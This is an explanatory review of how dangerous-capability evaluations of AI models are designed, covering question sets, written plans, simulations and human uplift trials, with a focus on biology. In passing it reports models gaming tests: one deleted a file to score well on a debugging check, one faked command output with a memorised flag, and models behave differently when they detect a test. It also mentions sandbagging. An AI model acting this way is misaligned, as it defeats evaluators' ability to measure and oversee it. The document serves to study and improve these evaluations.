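# Realism in dangerous-capability evaluations: whole tasks versus isolated questions

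## What a dangerous-capability test has to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could contribute to serious harm if someone, or the model itself, tried. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and some governments run their own. The harms are mostly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways their operators cannot control. The tests vary widely in how closely they resemble the harm. Some are exams, while others give a model a goal in a simulated company network, or have volunteers do laboratory work, some with help from an AI model and some with only the internet.

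*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, roughly what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are its behavioural tendencies. A model may know how to instruct someone in building a weapon and still refuse to do it. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model knows and could do, while other tests measure whether it would refuse.

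### From a score to a decision

A test score alone does little to show that a model is dangerous. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, writes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but it may be more useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry. Evaluators therefore need a threat model, a stated account of who would cause which harm, by which steps and with which resources.

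In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through a cybersecurity example in which an official has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and worries about attacks on critical infrastructure. The threat model narrows this to insiders, specifically software developers who work at the infrastructure and have no security training. The test can leave out programming skill and outside reconnaissance, because these developers can already program and know the site. They lack the ability to spread from one machine to others inside the network. The official's experts then set a threshold, in this example success in 10% of attempts, before anyone designs a test. Gekker and colleagues want the experts to agree on the threshold at this stage because a dispute over what counts as dangerous does far more damage once the results are in.

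The result then leads to a decision through the same chain in reverse. If the model clears the threshold, it supplies the missing capability that the threat model connects to a harm, so the official restricts the model or demands safeguards. Several developers have written such rules down as if-then commitments, which tie specified protections to specified capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, confirms that companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations when deciding whether to release models. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They did so without requiring proof that the models would help.

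### The range of formats

Evaluators have roughly seven formats to choose from. The table runs from the least to the most realistic.

| Format | What happens | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | The model picks one of the listed answers | Whether it could produce the answer without the list |
| Open question | The model writes an answer and a grader compares it with a known one | Whether it could put the answer to use |
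| Self-contained puzzle | The model solves one artificial problem with a checkable solution | Whether it could find its way to such a problem in a real system |
| Written plan | The model writes a complete plan and a grader marks it | Whether the plan would work, and for whom |
| Executed task in a simulation | The model acts in an imitation environment until it succeeds or runs out of budget | Whether real targets behave like the imitation |
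| Trial with people | Volunteers attempt a task with and without the model | Whether the volunteers resemble the people in the threat model |
| Observed real use | Investigators study what people or models did outside any test | What would have happened without the model |

A question set consists of separate questions, multiple-choice or open, each with a known answer. In a whole-task evaluation, the model, or a person using it, must carry a task from a stated goal to a checkable result. In hacking, the usual puzzle is the capture-the-flag challenge, which the model solves by recovering a hidden string of text, and the usual simulation is the cyber range, an imitation computer network for practising or testing attacks. Both normally contain a planted weakness, a flaw the builders add so that they know a solution exists. A long-form task requires a complete written plan, which graders score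 against an expert's rubric. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet.

Realism and completeness are separate properties, although the table combines them. Gekker and colleagues recommend a realistic task even when evaluators want to measure one narrow skill. A single step on real software can be more realistic than thirty steps through a toy network. A long-form task covers every step of a task, but nobody carries out any of them.

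Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, proposed a pyramid for assessing medical students with four levels, from bottom to top: knows, knows how, shows how, and does. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*, match multiple-choice papers to "knows", essays and problem-solving exercises to "knows how", simulated patients to "shows how", and only observation in a real clinic to "does". For dangerous capabilities, question sets would test "knows", written plans "knows how", and simulations and uplift trials "shows how", while only real use would demonstrate "does".

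Researchers have used the pyramid to assess language models as doctors. *MedQA-CS* (2024) places multiple-choice benchmarks on the two lower levels and builds a test for the third. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), models matched or beat general practitioners on static knowledge. On clinical cases, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, only reached the level of doctors with less than five years' experience, and the rest did worse. Those models are long out of date, and the gap may have closed since. But how they compared with the same doctors depended on the test format, so someone who had only the exam scores could misjudge how the models would compare on clinical cases.

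Tests at higher levels of Miller's pyramid may not always be better. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, called it a "sensible but still unproved assumption" that watching doctors in practice reflects their routine performance much better than testing them. Witheridge and colleagues object that simulated-patient exams show what a student does but not why. They cite a study of 65 students whose exam scores did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning. It was one small study at one school, but the same concern applies to testing AI models. When a model fails a long task, the result alone doesn't show whether it lacked a fact, lacked a skill or stopped too early. A question about the fact would have tested for it directly. Gekker and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints so that a failed run still yields information. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional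 Identity Formation* (2016), Miller himself held that no single method could capture medical practice.

### Validity, reproducibility and elicitation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability its builders claim it measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a personality questionnaire, which measures extraversion only if answers that indicate extraversion go together with extraverted behaviour in the world. Gekker and colleagues find a failure of this kind in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. A model gets the same mark for a correct answer whether it guessed, eliminated the wrong options or understood the subject.

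Realistic tasks can lack validity too. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored a model on whether its output matched a certain file. The model deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give another reason to doubt that a model's answers predict its actions. An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and turns its text into actions. An agent's inputs, possible actions, interactions with its surroundings and internal processing all differ from those of a bare model answering a questionnaire. They discuss questionnaires about values and say they leave out capability tests. But the difference in inputs also seems to apply to an exam question about hacking. The question provides the relevant facts in a paragraph, while an agent has to find them in files and command output.

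A test is reproducible if the same evaluator or another one can repeat it and get the same result. Question sets are easier to reproduce because the items and answer key stay fixed, while whole-task results vary between tasks and between runs of the same task. Long answers also need a judge, and many evaluators use an autograder, a language model that scores answers according to written guidance and can make errors of its own.

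Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and computing budget. Part of that budget is the token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt. Better elicitation can raise a model's score greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

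A test must also be able to detect differences in performance, and its scores need a point of comparison. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. It has a floor effect when every group scores so low that a real difference between groups cannot show. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task, helps readers interpret scores between these extremes.

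### What a pass and a fail can prove

If a step in a threat model requires certain knowledge, an AI model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply that step, so failing a question set that tests for it is evidence against danger. Passing shows only that the model has the knowledge, and leaves untested whether it can help with the other steps. Question sets are therefore good for ruling out danger from weak models, but they cannot rule it out for models that pass.

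With whole tasks, unlike isolated questions, success is more informative than failure. Completing a realistic task shows that a model has at least the capability the task requires, but a failure may reflect a poor scaffold or too small a budget rather than a lack of capability.

Each of these inferences has conditions. The knowledge must be necessary, with no other route to the harm, and the model must have no way of looking it up. A test without internet access may miss that the model could look it up, since real attackers have a connection. Another problem, which Barnett and Thiergart point out, is that a model that narrowly fails on every component skill may pick up what it lacks from the material it is given while it works, so near-misses are less reassuring than they seem.

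Evaluators also need to check how a model succeeded. Gekker and colleagues report a capture-the-flag challenge in which a model wrote out a command and its supposed output, including the correct flag, without interacting with the system. The solution had been in its training data, so the test had measured memory.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. This is hard to dispute as a general claim, but they acknowledge that a decision about misuse doesn't require an upper bound. Evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers could, which Barnett and Thiergart consider possible in principle, though they think current evaluations fall short of it. Evaluators can gain an advantage by working with versions of the model that have had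 no safety training, or by training it for the dangerous task. They lose much of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. If the threat is an AI system acting on its own, getting more out of the model than human attackers could is no longer enough, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

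### The arithmetic of chained steps

Most threat models involve a sequence of steps, and the probability of completing the whole sequence can be very different from the probability of completing one step. If an AI model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any error is fatal, then it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the length of task that a model completes with probability *s*, which is approximately ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). One simulated network attack has 32 steps, so under these assumptions a model would complete it with probability *p*³².

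| Model's behaviour at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% success, no recovery | 19.4% | about 14 steps |
| 99% success, no recovery | 72.5% | about 69 steps |
| 95% success, notices half its errors and retries once | 42.7% | about 26 steps |
| 95% success, notices every error and retries once | 92.3% | about 277 steps |

Over 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time usually fails, while one at 99% usually succeeds, even though both would score well on an exam. Allowing a retry helps even more than the higher accuracy. With one independent second attempt, the 95% model fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. It then succeeds at each step 99.75% of the time, which is better than the 99% model without a retry. A question set that scores only first answers gives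 a model no chance to notice and repair its errors, so it doesn't measure the ability that matters most in this table.

The assumption of independence is false in several ways, and their effects don't all go in the same direction. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple job, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, with the plan and all the knowledge provided. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the accuracy of the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further, and larger models were no less susceptible. "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected by the planted errors.

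Retries are not independent either. If a model failed a step because it doesn't know something, it will probably fail again for the same reason, and the 92.3% is then far too high. But a second attempt may go better than the first if the model learns something from the error message.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. If a model never errs on half of its tasks and succeeds at 90% of steps on the other half, its average is 95% per step. But it completes about 52% of the 32-step tasks, rather than the 19% it would complete if its per-step success rate were 95% on every task. Nearly all the tasks it completes are from the easy half.

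This last effect has confused a debate about real agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR measured agents' success against the time that people need for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that their data fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. His model predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%, but Kwa and colleagues found it was between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents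 Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that the success curve cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's analysis of such runs counts against a flat or falling risk for five frontier models in an older release of METR's data, but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human times.

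Although the table can't forecast any particular model's performance, it does show that results are sensitive to how well a model recovers from mistakes. Models' ability to recover has been changing. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found newer models markedly better at adapting to mistakes, whereas an older GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weak points of leading systems.

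### The evaluation gap

Even a valid, well-elicited score describes performance only on the kinds of task in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standardised set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can predict a similar result on other questions from that set, but real attacks are not drawn from it. The score can overstate what the model could do in a real attack, or understate it, since a model in an unconstrained setting may find approaches that the evaluators never tested for. Medical examiners met the same problem, which the review *Assessment of professional competence* summarises as "Competence is specific, not generic".

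Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between pre-release test results and real-world performance, and they trace it to three limitations. First, many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. The standard example is a multiple-choice test that models can answer using shortcuts. Second, benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use. Third, testing before release cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong.

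The evidence on real use comes from outside weapons and hacking. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. These failures of reliability in ordinary use make it plausible that test scores and real-world performance also differ for weapons and hacking, but they don't show how large the difference is or whether tests overstate or understate what models can do.

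More realistic tests can narrow parts of this gap. They remove multiple-choice shortcuts and more closely match the conditions in which models are used. They may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests, which matters because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. Realism does not help with a threat model that nobody thought of. There is also a limit to how realistic tests can be, because evaluating some dangerous capabilities can mean prompting a model to do dangerous things. Musheno argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and should not do so after recent containment failures.

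## Biology questions and written plans

Developers cannot test whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon by having people make one, so they have relied heavily on written questions. Ho and Berg's (2025) review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, covered the published biology tests of eight developers. By their count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

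### Three question sets

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-option questions on biology, hacking and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They based the questions on threat models. Their biology model runs from the idea for an attack through designing, building and testing an agent, and the questions cover what someone would need to know along the way. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so they used material that leads up to it, resembles it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

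WMDP is therefore only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and Li and colleagues checked how good a proxy it is. While writing the set, they had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers trained them to forget hazardous material. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the withheld ones. It doesn't show whether a model can use what it knows, because both sets tested recall in the same way.

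A model that guesses gets 25% on WMDP. In the original paper, the small model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biology questions and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3%. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered the set largely saturated. They also found that, across most public biology benchmarks, models were mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2024, covers ordinary laboratory research rather than weapons. Its questions, all multiple-choice, require a model to read a figure, find a fact in a paper, work with a DNA sequence or spot what is wrong with an experimental procedure. For the last of these, called ProtocolQA, the question writers put errors into published procedures. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have come close to full marks or passed human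 level on several parts. These include a set of gene-cloning scenarios that was very difficult at release, though *LABBench2* repeats the original LAB-Bench paper's caution about its measure of human performance on them.

The replacement benchmark from Laurent and colleagues has more than 1,900 tasks. Models mostly write their own answers, and they often have to find the right paper or open a file first. Scores fell for every model compared, by 26 to 46 percentage points depending on the model and the kind of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic framing, but they also wrote mostly new questions and made some harder on purpose, so the drop reflects both realism and added difficulty.

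Their figure and table tasks allow a cleaner comparison. Each task has three versions. The model receives an image of the figure or table, receives the whole paper that contains it, or must find the paper itself. Scores fell at each step from the first version to the third. Models could read the figures well enough, but much of the difficulty was in finding them.

Realism didn't always lower scores. On the new cloning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to do better with tools when the long DNA sequences came as files than when the sequences were in the prompt. The evidence is weak because there were only 14 cloning tasks, but it suggests that putting everything in the prompt can also understate what a model would do with ordinary software. In 2026, the original LAB-Bench has little room left to separate strong models. LABBench2 had plenty when it appeared, but newer models have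 since replaced the ones that Laurent and colleagues tested.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the closest of the three to a threat model. Its questions describe virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with an image, and the model has to work out why. The writers aimed for answers that an internet search would not turn up and that depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. In the format that SecureBio recommends, the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no others. Guessing rarely succeeds under this rule, because even a list of five statements allows 32 different selections. Models scored lower in this format than when they picked a single option or answered in their own words.

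Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions from their own specialities. The best model in June 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model beat the experts. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since a score of 43.8% leaves a lot of room for improvement. They are right that a model can beat the experts without saturating the test, but the o3 score is more than a year old and doesn't show how much room remains in 2026.

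The experts' low score also has two possible explanations. The questions may be very hard, or specialists may disagree about the answers. Ho and Berg note that the problems approach the limits of expert consensus, but they doubt that errors in the answer key explain much of the gap, given how thoroughly SecureBio reviewed the questions.

### How AISI writes its questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, writes its own questions and relies more on open questions than on multiple choice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open questions match how people use chat models and give the model no options to eliminate. AISI's questions call for answers of roughly 100 to 400 words.

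AISI's writers start by drafting questions that matter to a threat model and deciding who would be asking. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that writers often slip into "exam-like" questions. An examiner defines every term and supplies exactly the facts needed, while a novice with a failed experiment may describe the wrong symptom or start from a false belief. AISI's writers sometimes build such misconceptions into the question. They also avoid questions whose answers a model could have memorised or a simple search would find.

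Next, the evaluators write the grading guidance, which defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. The guidance has to fit the question. If full marks require two items from a list of five, for example, the question must ask for two. People or models then attempt the questions, usually over two or three rounds, and the evaluators revise the questions and guidance after each one.

The third step is elicitation. Evaluators tune prompts and tools on one portion of the questions and report results on another, so that the tuning can't inflate the final score. They typically collect five answers to each question and average the grades.

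Then they set up an autograder and check it against human experts. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ordered grades like these, it can count confusing "correct" with "incorrect" as a worse error than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". AISI's finished sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90, which means the remaining disagreement is between a tenth and a quarter of what chance would produce. That is good agreement for free-text answers, but it was measured only on models whose answers the experts graded. A grader that is accurate on a weak model's answers may misjudge a stronger model's, so for a new system AISI typically has experts grade 50 fresh answers per question set.

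Finally, the meaning of a human baseline depends on who takes part. Experts with plenty of time and web access come near the best that people can do, while novices in a hurry are closer to what a typical user would manage without the model. How participants are paid also matters. AISI tried a flat rate per answer with a bonus for correct ones, and found that some people gave short wrong answers to hard questions and moved on. If that happens in a baseline, a model can outscore experts who weren't really trying.

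### The case for questions

Once someone has written a question set, running it costs very little. WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 a question, and anyone can now use it to test a model. Ho and Berg criticize question sets but still call them the only kind of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison across developers and over time. They also found that, of the evaluations in use, only question sets had results an outsider could clearly interpret, because readers can look at sample questions.

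Question sets also have the advantage of breadth. LABBench2 includes 20 kinds of DNA and protein sequence task, which let Laurent and colleagues see that models did worst at picking out or handling short stretches within long sequences. Low scores on a broad set are also evidence that a model isn't dangerous, as Li and colleagues argue for WMDP.

Question sets can also give early warning. The dates in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, show models reaching AISI's benchmarks in this order:

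| Type of test | Standard | First model to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Open biology questions | Biologists with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions in text | Experts, who scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Written laboratory plans | Half marks or better on an expert's rubric | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions with photographs | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 |

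Someone tracking how models did on the open questions would have had most of a year's notice before models began writing workable plans. Three of the standards compare models with people and the fourth uses a rubric, so the order in which models met them is more reliable than the length of time between them.

The same results show why relative scores need care. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% above the expert baseline on the biology questions. The experts scored 38%, so the top score was about 61%, which still leaves nearly four in ten marks missed.

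### What the scores leave out

Ho and Berg object more to what the questions measure than to how difficult they are. Many WMDP items struck them as science-quiz questions. In ProtocolQA, a model finds an error inserted into a public procedure. An attacker could look up the correct version, and it is unclear how much the inserted errors resemble the ones people actually make. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it tests practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. Even so, they are reluctant to infer from any such score that a model would help an amateur.

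Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons raise two objections that no set of questions can resolve. Laboratory work takes manual skill, which people learn by doing, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but don't find them decisive, because expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

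These doubts bore on a decision in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic reserves this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It did not claim that Claude Opus 4 could do so. It called the step precautionary and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model, though it had been able to rule them out for every earlier one. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the existing tests that models enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. These judgements are compatible because low scores had helped to rule out the danger for earlier models, and high scores removed that reassurance even if they did not show that the danger was real.

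The alternatives to question sets were no clearer at the time. Anthropic had also run a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, and it set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so five times their score would be 125%. Without the rubric, Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went that high. Some of this secrecy keeps dangerous details out of circulation, but disclosing the maximum score would pose little danger.

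Ho and Berg conclude that reducing the uncertainty may require harder evaluations. Evaluators could raise the difficulty a little each time models pass, but every pass then draws a new objection, such as that the questions only tested facts, the advice was only useful to an expert, or the novices had good equipment. A developer could go through the whole series without ever getting a result that justified an expensive step such as delaying a release. It would be better to agree first on what evidence would justify that step, then build a test that could provide it, even if the test is slow. For biological weapons, the obvious candidate is a randomised uplift trial in which laypeople try to produce a harmless virus from start to finish.

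This argument is persuasive for decisions that demand large sacrifices, where a developer or government will have to convince reluctant people. It is weaker for precautions like Anthropic's, for which reasonable doubt is enough. A trial meant to be decisive may also leave the question unsettled. Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory study can overstate a model's help by supplying equipment that attackers would struggle to get, and understate it by giving volunteers less time than a determined group would take. If volunteers succeeded both with and without the model, the trial would show a serious danger that restrictions on AI models would do little to reduce.

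Another complaint is that the common question sets barely cover some subjects. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They checked a language model's classifications against 597 questions that people had labelled, then had it classify all 194,955 questions. Only 17 questions dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 with offensive hacking. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

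The gap Prandi and colleagues found is real, but it is in general benchmarks. Their six include MMLU, a large collection of academic and professional exam questions, and question sets on common sense and social bias, but not WMDP, LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test. They chose sets that developers commonly report, plus one newer exam, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests that are often confidential. Their count shows that a developer can't offer good marks on general benchmarks as evidence that a model is safe, but not that dangerous capabilities go untested.

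### Long-form tasks

AISI developed long-form tasks as a format between short questions and uplift trials. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, starts from the idea that a useful scientific assistant should be able to give someone complete instructions for reaching a goal. Each task makes a broad request. A good plan runs to more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about ten times the length of an ordinary answer, and would take a human expert several hours to write.

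The rubric runs from 0 to 10, and its levels are cumulative, so a plan must meet every requirement for levels 1 to 6 to earn a 6. The autograder works upwards and stops at the first level where something is missing. A score below 5 means the plan lacks a fundamental component and would fail if someone followed it. Plans that score 5 or more count as feasible, and higher scores mean a greater chance of success.

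A score that stops at the first failure doesn't reflect the rest of the plan. Suppose two plans miss the same essential item and both get 2 out of 10. With that item, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. To distinguish such plans, AISI also awards partial credit. The autograder treats all the requirements as a single list, makes each worth 1 to 4 points according to its importance and difficulty, and reports the share of points the plan earned. The main score indicates whether the plan would work as written, while partial credit can show that a model lacks only one fact needed for a good plan.

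The autograder marks each plan ten times, and AISI reports the median, so a single unusual score has little effect. This corrects only for random variation. If the autograder applies a requirement too leniently every time, the median will be too high.

AISI tests each model under several conditions. The model may work from memory, search the web, or receive relevant papers chosen by experts. It may answer once, or revise its plan after standard follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of itself. A person using a chatbot for a difficult project would probably go back and forth with it, so testing only single answers could underestimate the help available.

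The published example from 2024 is harmless. The model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide by changing the DNA in its chloroplasts, which pollen does not carry, so that the change won't spread to other plants. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, and the autograder rated 86% of its plans feasible. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 61%. Giving Claude the selected papers raised its score by 30%, while o1-preview gained little from outside information.

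Human experts then checked a small number of the plans that had passed and downgraded more than 70% of them. The downgraded plans often referred to a generic vector, the DNA that carries a new gene into the cell, when the rubric required a named one. The experts applied the rubric more strictly than the autograder had.

This doesn't mean that 70% of the plans would have failed in a laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming the vector matters much for success. Either it does and the autograder was passing bad plans, or it doesn't and the rubric was failing good ones. A plan could also receive a lower grade and still reach the threshold of 5. AISI gives experts only plans that the autograder has already passed, so the check could find plans that deserved a lower grade but none that deserved a higher one. The 86% is therefore best read as the share of plans that satisfied one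 lenient grader.

Graders can also err in the other direction, because a plan that takes a valid route the rubric's writers didn't think of will get a low score. Pencharz and colleagues report that grades correlated strongly with experts' grades after several rounds of revision, but little of that work carries over to the next task, so rubrics take a lot of work to produce. They also set the threshold with advice from only a few experts and had no human baseline, so nobody knew how many specialists would have written a feasible petunia plan in the same format.

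LABBench2 avoids the problem of lenient grading in its cloning tasks. The model must design a complete procedure and write it in a simple format that a program can read. The program then simulates the procedure and checks whether it yields the intended DNA. This works because the outcome of a cloning procedure is predictable enough to compute, which is not true of most laboratory work.

According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), models first wrote feasible plans in late 2024 on long-form tasks about dual-use biology, meaning work with both beneficial and harmful applications. Two models now grade the plans, and a score below 5 still means that something essential is missing. AISI then confirmed in a laboratory that selected plans were feasible. This is much better evidence than a second reading of the text, though testing only selected plans can't show how often a plan with a passing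 grade would work. AISI has also found that non-experts write feasible plans more often with a model than with the internet alone.

In the same results, models could do parts of one task well before they could do the whole. AISI had models design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, with web search and specialist software. By late 2025 models could find the necessary sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't name them, but they still struggled to produce a finished design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. A question about any single part of the task would have missed this failure. Even a finished design is only a text file, and neither it nor a written plan tests what happens when an experiment fails and someone has to work out why. Pencharz and colleagues expect this trial and error to be a major bottleneck, so they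 leave open whether good plans predict success in the lab.

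## Biology trials in which people do the work

Uplift trials estimate how much an AI model helps when people do the work, whereas question sets and long-form tasks test the model on its own. Researchers have had volunteers write plans, solve biology problems on a computer and work in a laboratory. The gains from AI were large for the written plans and computer problems but uncertain for the laboratory work.

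The early trials all concerned planning an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four of them. In a 2023 study, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group using only the internet, so the researchers could not tell how much the students would have found without chatbots. The RAND Corporation and OpenAI included such a group in their trials, which had 45 and 100 participants respectively. Neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but published few details.

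Peppin and colleagues asked for trials with clear control variables and conditions close to those of a real attempt. They also wanted researchers to study the whole chain from an idea to a release, because finding information is only an early stage, and no study had linked it to success at later ones. This advice has held up better than their 2024 conclusion that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. They were judging much weaker models than today's, and relied partly on trials that could have missed a modest effect.

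### Plans for acquiring a weapon

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several later planning trials. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps of acquisition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, contracted through the companies SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte did the grading.

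People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic measures such gains with an uplift ratio, which divides performance with the model by performance without it. The ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does, so Ho and Berg could not tell whether a fivefold gain was possible in one such trial.

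In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the result a lot. The experts also judged plans that nobody carried out. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. The trials are still reasonable evidence that models could help non-experts plan by 2025. Earlier trials with an internet comparison had not clearly shown this, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

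### Problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) instead gave novices problems with known answers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

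The material came from eight benchmarks, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants in the AI condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's. Unlike the version of Claude in Anthropic's trials, these models kept their safeguards, but about 90% of the people using them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

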